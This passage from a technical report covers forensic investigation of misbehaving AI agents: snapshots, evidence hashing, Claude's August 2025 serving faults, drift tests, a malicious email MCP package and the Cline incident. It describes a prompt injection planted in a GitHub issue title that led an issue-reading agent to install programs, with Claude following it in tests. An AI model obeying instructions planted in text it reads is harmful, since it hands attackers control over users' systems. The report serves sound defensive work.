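4. The container software adds the container's settings and any files that have changed since it started, and packs everything into one archive on the machine's disk.
5. The processes carry on from where they stopped.

The last step suits a company that suspects a human intruder. As Kubernetes (2022) explains, the company can study the copy in a sandbox without the intruder noticing. The step suits the invoice agent less well, because the agent would resume its uploads after a short pause, so the engineer would have to cut off its access first.

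Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023) puts a secret phrase into the memory of a small test container, takes a checkpoint, and finds the phrase in the archive with an ordinary text search. The invoice company could search for the stranger's address in the same way. If the PDF converter and the harness ran as separate processes, and the address turned up in the converter's memory but not the harness's, the company would have good reason to suspect the converter.

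A checkpoint covers only one container. If the harness and the converter are in different containers, the engineer needs two checkpoints, and they will show slightly different moments. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* proposes checkpointing whole groups of containers, but to start programs faster and recover from faults rather than to support investigations. *KEP-2008* warns that checkpoints can also fail when a container uses a graphics chip, because CRIU needs a special plug-in for each type of device. This would affect a company that ran the model on its own hardware, but not the invoice company.

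Even a complete checkpoint captures only one moment, so it may hold no trace of a script that finished a second earlier. Stoyanov and colleagues take checkpoints every two or three seconds and save only the memory that has changed since the last one. In one test, they planted a short program that stole data from a web server's memory and sent it out without writing anything to disk. The container's logs and files showed no sign of it, but the researchers used 19 checkpoints taken over 43 seconds to recover the program's code, the address it had contacted and the data it had sent. An attacker could still act between checkpoints, and the tests used small programs and attacks that the researchers staged themselves.

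A snapshot of a virtual machine can cover more than a checkpoint. If it includes memory, it holds the operating system and every program on the machine, including an upload script that the agent had started outside its container. But many cloud snapshots copy only the disks, as in Microsoft's procedure for collecting legal evidence on its Azure cloud. An engineer who followed that procedure and then deleted the machine would lose the agent's working memory, just as if they had killed the agent.

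On some systems, responders can't recover even the disk unless someone has prepared for it in advance. In one investigation Microsoft describes, responders tried to snapshot a compromised machine's disk but found that nobody had configured the Azure restore points they needed, and there were no backups.

Copying the files and the memory at different times can produce a misleading record. For example, the harness's memory might refer to a version of the notes file that the agent has since overwritten. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by waiting for any tool call in progress to finish, then freezing the container and copying its memory and files before letting it continue. The system was built to let agents undo mistakes, but an investigator could use the same procedure, though waiting for the tool call would be unwise if that call was the upload.

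### What the copy leaves out

A snapshot of the invoice company's server does not include the provider's model, the mailbox or the accounting system. It may show that the agent sent a request to change a supplier's bank details, but only the accounting system holds the current details. Guo and colleagues partly address this by routing the agent's database requests through a program that saves the old values before each change, which would give an investigator a precise list of what the agent altered. Their prototype works only with databases and must be in place before the agent makes the changes.

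A checkpoint captures only the local side of an open connection. It records the address at the other end and any data waiting to be sent, but not what the other computer did with the data it received. The local side can still be valuable because programs have to decrypt data to use it, so memory may hold a readable copy. In another test by Stoyanov and colleagues, a web application's memory contained the readable text of an attack that was checking whether the administrator's password began with a 7.

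Open connections also make agents harder to copy and restart. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that the standard software for calling models, including OpenAI's, keeps connections open for long periods, which the usual copying methods cannot handle safely. Their system moves these connections into a separate program outside the snapshot, so an investigator would have to preserve that program's memory too.

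An access token in the snapshot identifies the account the agent was using, but it may have expired by the time anyone examines it, or the engineer may have revoked it during the response. The token also does not show everything the agent did with the account. The company needs the access logs from the mailbox and the accounting system for that, and should request them before those services delete the logs.

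Restarting the copy to test a possible cause is risky if its credentials still work. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents repeated irreversible actions, and that single-use tokens an agent had already used reappeared in its restored memory. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that the outside world may also have changed since the copy was made, so an approval or a list of recipients in the copy may be out of date. A restarted invoice agent should therefore have no route to the real mailbox or payment system.

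### Proving that nobody changed the evidence

OpenClaw's transcripts are ordinary files in the user's home folder, so an agent with permission to edit files and run commands there could rewrite them. While the agent is working normally, the company should therefore send its logs to a machine the agent cannot write to. Any snapshot should be moved there as soon as it is made. Kubernetes leaves its checkpoints on the machine where the agent was running, so the engineer has to move them.

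The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the full contents of a file. Changing even one character changes the code, so anyone can later check the copy against the original hash. Microsoft's tool offers both SHA-256 and the older MD5, but MD5 is less reliable because people have long been able to construct different files with the same MD5 hash.

Stoyanov and colleagues include the hash of each snapshot in the next one, so altering an early snapshot invalidates all the later hashes. Somebody who can rewrite the whole series of snapshots can still recompute every hash, so at least the latest hash has to be kept somewhere else.

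In Microsoft's procedure, a script takes the disk snapshots and copies them to storage in a separate account that only the security team can enter. The storage is write-once with a legal hold, so nobody can edit or erase the copies. The script puts the hashes in a separate vault, along with the keys needed to read any encrypted disks. Only two people on the team can change who has access. When an investigator needs a disk, one of them creates a read-only link that works only from the investigator's network address and expires after eight hours.

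Azure logs who took each snapshot and when, and the company can log each use of a link. These records supply much of the chain of custody. This automatic logging is an advantage over copying a physical drive by hand, although the security training organisation SANS notes that cloud providers designed snapshots for backups.

Microsoft's claim that its automation guarantees that nobody altered the evidence is too strong. The script computes the hash from a temporary copy after moving the snapshot, so the hash cannot reveal earlier changes. No hash can show whether the agent edited its transcript before the snapshot. If an attacker controls the operating system of the machine that takes the snapshot, the snapshot itself may be false, as Stoyanov and colleagues acknowledge.

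### The costs of a capture

Measured times are mostly short, though they come from small systems.

| System | Method | Delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test container with three processes (Kubernetes) | Full checkpoint | 0.12 s | 8.6 MiB |
| Small web application (Stoyanov and colleagues) | Full checkpoint | 0.26 s | 8.6 MB |
| | Changes only | 0.24 s | 0.55 MB |
| NGINX web server (Stoyanov and colleagues) | Full checkpoint | 1.27 s | 217 MB |
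| | Changes only | 1.19 s | 15 MB |
| E2B agent sandbox (Dong and colleagues) | Virtual machine, changes only | 1.07 s | Not given |
| CubeSandbox agent sandbox (Dong and colleagues) | Virtual machine | 0.84 s | Not given |

Machines with more memory take longer to snapshot. Dong and colleagues cite a figure of about 4 seconds per gibibyte from E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents. At that rate, a machine with 16 gibibytes would be frozen for about 64 seconds, close to the 60 seconds assumed for the invoice agent's snapshot. Kubernetes cancels a checkpoint that takes more than two minutes unless the administrator allows longer.

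Saving only the changes reduces storage far more than it reduces the delay. With a checkpoint every 3 seconds, NGINX would produce about 18 GB an hour, compared with roughly 260 GB for full copies. But it would be frozen for about 1.2 of every 3 seconds, or 40% of the time. Few companies would accept this on a busy server except for a short period after an alarm.

Frequent snapshots may slow agents less than they slow web servers, because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. Guo and colleagues take snapshots during these waits, and report that their system added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for administrative tasks. A company that already took regular snapshots for recovery would have a recent one when the alarm went off, possibly from before the first upload.

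Kubernetes does not delete old checkpoints automatically, and *KEP-2008* warns that they can fill the disk until the system marks the machine as unhealthy. Kubernetes may respond to the full disk by shutting down containers on that machine, possibly including the agent whose state the engineer was trying to save.

The copy is also a security risk. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* page, it contains everything that was in memory, including private data and possibly encryption keys. Whoever owns the archive can read it. The invoice agent's copy includes suppliers' bank details, the text of recent emails and the tokens for the mailbox and the accounting system. Much of this is unrelated to the incident, and privacy law or a contract may limit how long the company can keep it. Encrypting the archive helps, but Stoyanov and colleagues say that simple methods are too slow for large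 snapshots. The company should also replace every credential in the snapshot, even those that show no sign of misuse, because anyone who obtains the archive could otherwise use them.

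## Claude's faulty answers of August 2025: a change in behaviour without an attacker

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving system made some Claude models give worse answers. Nobody had attacked the company, and the models' weights were not the problem. A snapshot of a customer's machine would have preserved the bad answers but not their cause, which was on servers the customer could not see. Anthropic explained the faults that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

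### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, later on some platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely words received high probabilities | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or 12 (Opus 3) | Not published |

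The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Some ordinary requests went to the servers set up for that version. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so a server that had wrongly received one message would probably receive the follow-up messages too. As a result, some users had very bad sessions while others noticed nothing.

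The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks at random among the likely ones. On TPUs, the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) ran some of these calculations at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. They could therefore give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different bug, in a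 shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. An engineer who sent a failed request again might well have got a good answer.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. It quickly found part of the problem. According to a company notice that Willison (2025) quotes, a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until August 28. The dates match those of the corrupted output, but Sonnet 4 had the same fault for another five days. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of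 notices on its status page, described two faults as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a syntax error, for example, sees the error message and corrects the line, so it still passes the test. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a healthy model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, and that misrouting turns half the answers it affects from right to wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.4 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 8 points, which would be noticeable, but only if the benchmark's requests were routed the same way as customers' requests.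 Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Privacy rules also hindered the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at customers' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. This protection is reasonable, and a customer investigating an incident can let the engineers see a conversation by reporting it.

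OpenAI learned more from such reports when users complained about Codex, its coding agent, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) says the team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced the answers. They found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

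### Four kinds of drift

People use "drift" for several different changes, and the evidence for each is in a different record.

| What changed | Record that shows it | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Exact model version for each answer; the provider's changelog | Customer and provider |
| The serving system | Deployment and routing logs | Provider |
| Instructions or settings | Full requests as sent; version history of the harness and its settings | Whoever runs the harness |
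| Memory built up over a long run | Context at each step; earlier versions of the agent's notes | Whoever runs the harness |

A provider can put a different model behind an old name. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one model from the French developer Mistral to an entirely different, larger model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Together AI listed the change in its public changelog, but a customer who logged only the model name it requested would have seen no difference in its logs. People who use a model through a website may have even less information. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which compared Claude models through a website, had to rely on visible model names and timestamps.

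The August faults were in the serving system. The customer can't see the provider's logs, but it can record the exact time of each answer and any request identifier to help the provider find the right log entry.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes trouble with Claude Code's settings and instructions in spring 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and it reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but scores later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. The API that other companies' software uses to call the models was unaffected.

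A changed instruction is not always innocent, however. In three incidents in 2025, xAI deployed a modified system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) to the version of its Grok model on the social network X. It blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees. In such a case, the version history would show what changed, but investigators would still have to find out who changed it and why.

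An agent can get worse because of its memory, even if its software doesn't change. Tibo reports that Codex did worse in evaluations the more often compaction had replaced its earlier context with a summary. In Claude Code, a bug in the harness looked like a failing memory. Starting on March 26, the harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but instead cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its actions. Even a customer who could not decrypt the reasoning could have seen from the saved requests that it was disappearing.

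Restarting the agent is a poor way to tell these causes apart, because a new session has no accumulated summaries and may also reach a different server. If the invoice agent then behaved normally, the company would not know whether the long conversation or a faulty server had caused the problem.

### Testing for a change from outside

Ordinary monitoring counts errors and delays, so it can miss a degraded model that still answers on time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that silent changes to a model can take from a day to several weeks to notice. Customers can look for these changes by studying the model's answers.

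One odd answer is weak evidence that a model is faulty, because identical requests can produce different answers. Suppose a healthy model answers a question oddly 2% of the time, a faulty one does so 10% of the time, and the model is faulty on one day in a hundred. One odd answer raises the chance that the model is faulty only from 1% to about 5%. If the company asks the question 100 times and gets 10 odd answers, it has much stronger evidence, since a healthy model would give that many or more only about 3 times in 100,000. But the company can make this comparison only if it already knows how often a healthy model answers the question oddly.

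A two-sample test does the same for whole sets of answers:

1. Choose fixed prompts and settings, ask each prompt many times, and store the answers as a baseline.
2. Ask the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
3. Calculate a distance between the old answers and the new ones.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them into two groups at random, and calculate the distance between the groups. Repeat this many times.
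5. Count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one. If this almost never happens, the answers have probably changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out this approach for language models. They used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

Here S is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the groups in brackets. In their version, similarity is the number of positions where two answers have the same token, so for one-word answers it is 1 or 0. If a model used to answer "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%, and now answers "red" 60% and "blue" 40%, the distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. With no change it would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

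In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with about 10 answers per passage and up to 50 tokens per answer. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its output. They then compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with the weights Meta had published, and 11 of the services gave a different distribution of answers. They point out that the test can also compare a service with itself at an earlier date, which is the comparison an investigator needs to detect drift.

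*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of hourly checks by this method at $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, against $0.14 for its own method. That method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. It was sensitive enough to detect a single step of additional training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which checks how a service's words rank among the probabilities of a reference model that the tester runs locally, so it can't be used for a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

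In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues got similar sensitivity from text alone. They search for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness at its lowest setting, the model sometimes answers with one token and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then take only three answers per prompt in each later check. If the ties were exact, an unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row on any one prompt in a quarter of checks, but on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the Mistral replacement.

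A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. To avoid this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each check uses 800 short requests. In trials on a self-hosted model, the system detected a new model, new serving software and a compressed version of the model at the next check after each change. A slight reduction in the model's randomness took 18 checks to detect.

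*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent method, which was designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model. It asks models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. It needs five such questions and 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced in the paper. The method detected most complete substitutions among 16 models.

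Any of these tests might have missed the August faults in their early weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a check of 250 requests would include about two affected ones, too few to change the distribution noticeably. At the 16% peak, it would include about 40. A test that checks only the first word would also miss a Thai greeting halfway through an answer.

### What a detected change proves

A positive test shows that the answers changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could trigger an alarm even when the model stayed the same, and they say this kind of test cannot distinguish a substituted model from other changes in the service. Providers do not always explain the cause. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted several in 2025 about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. But when Leshin and colleagues flagged a change in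 December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

The timing of a change is still useful evidence if changes are rare. The log-probability study covered 189 services for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a change would fall in the same week as an unrelated incident about once in 60 cases. Timing would be useless as evidence for a service like DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2, which triggered an alarm at nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues in November 2025.

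Ordinary work logs make a weaker baseline than fixed prompts, because the work changes too. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis Claude wrote and a programmer called benvanik published, covers 6,852 of his Claude Code sessions. The agent read 6.6 files per edit in early February and 2.0 in late March. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the "good" period covered two weeks, and benvanik had also begun running many more agents at once. The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, and pointed to two changes in the default reasoning settings. Anthropic later confirmed that one of those two had made answers worse, so benvanik had noticed a real change but probably misidentified its cause.

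If nobody recorded a baseline, an investigator can sometimes compare the suspect service with another host of the same model. In August 2025 the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, so answers from there could have served as a reference for Anthropic's own service. But hosts also differ for harmless reasons, and the comparison becomes impossible once the provider retires the model.

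The invoice company would do better to run two sets of tests every day and store the results with the exact model version and settings. The first set would send fixed questions straight to the model. The second would run a few sample invoices through a copy of the whole agent, with its current notes but no access to real payments. If the results of both changed, the company would look first at the model and the serving system. If only the invoice results changed, it would look at the harness, its instructions and the notes. In spring 2026, Claude Code was getting worse, but tests of the first kind would have shown nothing wrong with Claude.

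If neither changed, drift would be a less likely explanation for the uploads, though both tests could still miss a fault that affects few requests. The company would have more reason to examine the PDF converter and the mailbox. The tests could miss an attack through either one, because clean sample invoices contain no planted instructions and a converter that secretly copies files can still return the correct text.

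## The postmark-mcp package and the Cline release: a tampered tool and a planted instruction

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents, worked correctly while secretly sending copies of emails to a stranger, as the invoice company's PDF converter might be doing. Five months later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, probably after planting instructions in text that another agent read. In both cases, an investigator who looked only at what the agent appeared to do could have blamed the model.

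### A hidden copy of every email

The email tool, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server, a small program that offers an agent tools such as "send an email". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The owner of Postmark, a commercial email delivery service, was developing a genuine MCP server on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm before the incident.

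The Hacker News (2025) reports that the copied package appeared on September 15. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added a line that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring system flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and reported it on September 25. Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already installed kept running.

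The tampered version came out only two days after the first, although Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. Koi's estimate of the damage is also weak. It counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those were clean early versions, and one organisation can download a package many times, so far fewer organisations may have been affected.

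Suppose the invoice agent had used this tool to send payment notices to suppliers. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the full code of version 1.0.18, in which the tool returns a message number, the recipient and the subject after each email, but nothing about the hidden copy. The agent would have had no way of noticing the theft, and its transcript would show only ordinary emails.

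The transcript could still help clear the model. The tool accepted eight inputs from the agent, none of them for blind copies. If the stranger's address was on the delivered emails but not in the agent's tool calls, something must have added it after the model produced those calls.

The tool handed each email, with its extra recipient, to the real Postmark service, and Postmark's servers delivered both copies. A network monitor at the company would have recorded only normal-looking encrypted connections to Postmark. Snyk's advice to block the stranger's domain on the company's own network would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's servers sent them. The best evidence is in Postmark's delivery logs, which Koi and Snyk both tell users to check. A gateway that decrypts outgoing traffic would also have shown the extra recipient.

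The tool could also send email using templates, and the code for that did not add the hidden copy. A company that tested the tool with a template would have found nothing wrong. But emails sent with templates can be left off the list of those the stranger could have read.

### An instruction in the title of a bug report

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where users report problems by opening "issues". On December 21, 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and respond. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger this agent and that it could run commands on its machine. The issue's title went directly into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could use the title to tell the agent to install a program.

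The agent could not read the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared stored files with a nightly release job that could. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore plant files for the release job to run. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026), the security researcher who discovered this, describes reporting it privately on January 1 and trying several more times to reach the company. Khan published the finding on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

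By then someone had already used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue opened on January 28. The issue's title repeated text from Khan's tests in a public copy of the repository.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 28 | A stranger opens the issue and changes its title about five minutes later |
| January 31 to February 3 | The nightly release job fails in unusual ways |
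| February 9 | Cline removes the agent and replaces its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have Cline's credentials and that these still work |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

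Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) opens misleadingly by saying that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the flaw by then, and the actor used a token that had leaked earlier.

Nobody has publicly proved every step of this attack. Khan called the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. Cline's account explains how the weakness could have exposed its credentials, but not how this particular token leaked. Bargury attributes the whole attack to one GitHub account with high confidence, and thinks it was probably a demonstration by someone looking for security flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is unclear who was responsible or what they wanted.

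The mistake with the token matters for any plan that starts by revoking credentials. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The company now tests the credential itself to confirm it no longer works.

Version 2.3.0 contained the normal Cline program and a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent whose disk records Gruber and Hilgert studied. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates the severity low because OpenClaw is not malicious. Bargury strongly disagrees because whoever held the token could have published anything.

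The script that installed OpenClaw ran during Cline's installation, before anyone had given Cline's model anything to do. A company that found OpenClaw on a developer's computer might well have suspected the model anyway, because Cline can run commands and could have installed another agent for some task.

### Comparing versions

To show that a package is at fault, an investigator can compare it with an earlier version:

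1. Copy the installed files before anyone updates or removes them.
2. Compute a hash of each file, and record the version and the installation date.
3. Get the previous version from a trusted source and compare the two file by file.
4. Check who published each version, and how.
5. Compare the installation date with the date of the first suspicious event.

For postmark-mcp, the third step is nearly enough to identify the cause. Snyk found that the hidden blind copy was the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. If the first blind copy in a company's delivery log came just after the company installed 1.0.16, investigators would have little reason to keep examining the model.

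Version numbers are less reliable. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. The settings file that Snyk prints for version 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, though this may be Snyk's mistake. The program also reported its version to agents as 1.0.0, so a company that logged only that number would have recorded a version that OSV does not list as malicious.

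Hashes avoid this problem, but an investigator needs the right one. The hash in the OSV record identifies the imported report, not the package. Someone who compared it with the hash of their installed package would find a mismatch and might wrongly conclude that their copy was safe. The developer's deletion also removed the official copies from npm. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* page still lists version 1.0.18 and notes that the package did not declare where its source code was.

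Cline found that the main program in its 2.3.0 release had the same hash as the one in 2.2.3. Only the package's settings file had changed, with a new version number and the installation script. An inventory that hashed only the main program would have missed the tampering.

The Cline release was detected sooner because of how it was published to npm. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes after publication. An automated job on GitHub had published earlier releases with an attestation, a signed record linking each package to its source code. This release, version 2.3.0, came from an ordinary account and had no attestation. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found the same difference in npm's records. Despite the early warning, people downloaded the release about 4,000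 times before Cline withdrew it.

The same check would not have caught postmark-mcp. One developer published both the clean and the tampered versions, and attestations show only where a package came from, not whether its author is honest.

All these comparisons are easier with a software inventory, a list of the components on each machine with their versions and hashes. Koi notes that MCP servers are often missing from inventories because developers install them without telling the security team. Snyk offers a tool that lists a project's models, agents, MCP servers and datasets. The invoice company should save an inventory every day and keep the old ones, along with the package files, because an inventory made after the incident would show only what the company had installed by then.

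### Labelling the text an agent reads

The agent that read Cline's issues received the stranger's instruction as text, so investigators need the agent's exact context and the source of each passage in it. A list of packages would have been little help.

Khan reproduces the template that Cline's developers used, which begins with their instructions and then has slots for the issue's number, title and author. The model received the filled-in template as one block of text. Someone who found only that block might think the developers had told the agent to install the program. The template shows that the instruction to install it was in the title slot, which any GitHub user could fill.

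The invoice company could have its harness save a label with every passage. An invented example might look like this:

| Passage | Where the harness got it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| "Process all new invoices" | Settings file, version 12 | The company's engineers |
| Text of an invoice | PDF attached to email 4417 | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| A purchase order | Accounting system | The company's staff |
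| "Send copies to this address" | Agent's notes, line added July 3 | The agent, just after it read email 4417 |

The last row needs the most care. If the label said only "agent's notes", the instruction would look like the agent's own idea. The harness should also record what the agent had read before it wrote the line, so that investigators can trace the line back to the email as a possible source, though this would not prove that the instruction came from there.

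The harness also has to save the text as the agent read it, because the original may later change or disappear. The stranger changed the title of the Cline issue to "user error" about five minutes after opening it, and the issue later disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the first title from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. A company's email has no public archive, and an attacker's other files may also be lost. Bargury reports being unable to recover the deleted scripts that the planted instruction led to, although the same report lists one of them as recovered.

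A label shows where a passage came from, but not whether it caused the action. Matching details make the link much stronger. If the title names an unusual program and the agent then installs that program, coincidence is very unlikely. Khan also tried a similar instruction in a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude followed it in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many attempts there were.

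Investigators also cannot tell from an instruction's wording who planted it. Since the stranger had copied Khan's test, they could distinguish the attacker from the researcher only by the accounts and dates. Bargury's first findings, in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), came from an AI tool that identified the suspicious account within five minutes. Bargury updated them after Khan confirmed owning two other accounts.

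### What a reinstall removes

Killing the process would have destroyed little of the evidence about either package, because the tampered files were on disk. Reinstalling or updating the package would have destroyed more of that evidence.

| Response | postmark-mcp | Cline 2.3.0 | Cline's issue-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Tampered files remain | Tampered settings file and OpenClaw remain | Context and temporary files disappear with the machine |
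| Reinstall or update | A clean replacement removes the hidden copy and the proof of it | Settings file is replaced; OpenClaw remains | A new run starts with the same weakness |
| Isolate and take a snapshot | Files can be compared; memory may hold a recent email | Files can be compared; memory shows whether OpenClaw was running | Context and installed program survive, if someone acts during the run |

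Postmark told users to remove the false package immediately, and Cline told them to update Cline and uninstall OpenClaw. This was sensible advice for stopping the harm, but neither company suggested keeping a copy first.

A developer who only updated Cline would have replaced the one file that showed where OpenClaw came from. An investigator would then find a clean copy of Cline and an agent that nobody remembered installing. npm's logs and download cache might still show version 2.3.0, unless someone had cleared them. If the developer also uninstalled OpenClaw, the machine might hold no trace of the incident.

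A reinstall, like a restart, can lead a company to blame the wrong thing. If the invoice company rebuilt its agent, got a clean PDF converter in the process and saw the uploads stop, it might blame the model and never replace the credentials that the old converter could have read.

Restarting carries the opposite risk, because some systems fetch the newest version of a tool each time they start. A company using postmark-mcp 1.0.15 on September 16 could have restarted its agent two days later and received the tampered version.

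The evidence a company saves also affects how much it has to repair. Snyk advised people who had installed Cline 2.3.0 to replace every credential accessible on the machine, while Plate wrote that this was unnecessary. They disagree about whether OpenClaw ran, since it could have exposed credentials only if it did. Likhith describes it as installing a permanent background service, but Plate says that the release neither installed nor started that service. Plate is probably right, since the script contained only the command to install the package. A memory snapshot could show whether OpenClaw was running on a particular machine when the snapshot was taken. A company that had already removed everything would have to rely on its logs or replace the credentials to be safe.

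Some tests would have been difficult even in isolation. In the code Snyk published, postmark-mcp contacts Postmark when it starts and exits if it gets no answer. An investigator who restarted it on a machine without network access would see an error message and no hidden copy. The test would need a simulated Postmark service that accepted emails and recorded the recipients. Reading the code is quicker when the tampering is one plain line, but other attackers hide their changes better.

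GitHub ran the agent that read Cline's issues on a temporary machine that disappeared after each job, so nobody had to decide whether to terminate it. By default, the GitHub version of Claude Code also leaves most of the agent's messages and tool results out of the job's log, because anyone can read a public project's logs and they might contain passwords. Khan therefore had to turn on debug logging in the copied repository. To investigate such an agent, a company needs to send the full transcript to private storage while the job is running. The risk extended beyond Cline's project. Microsoft (2026) found that the same Claude Code software could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub.

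### Where the explanations overlap

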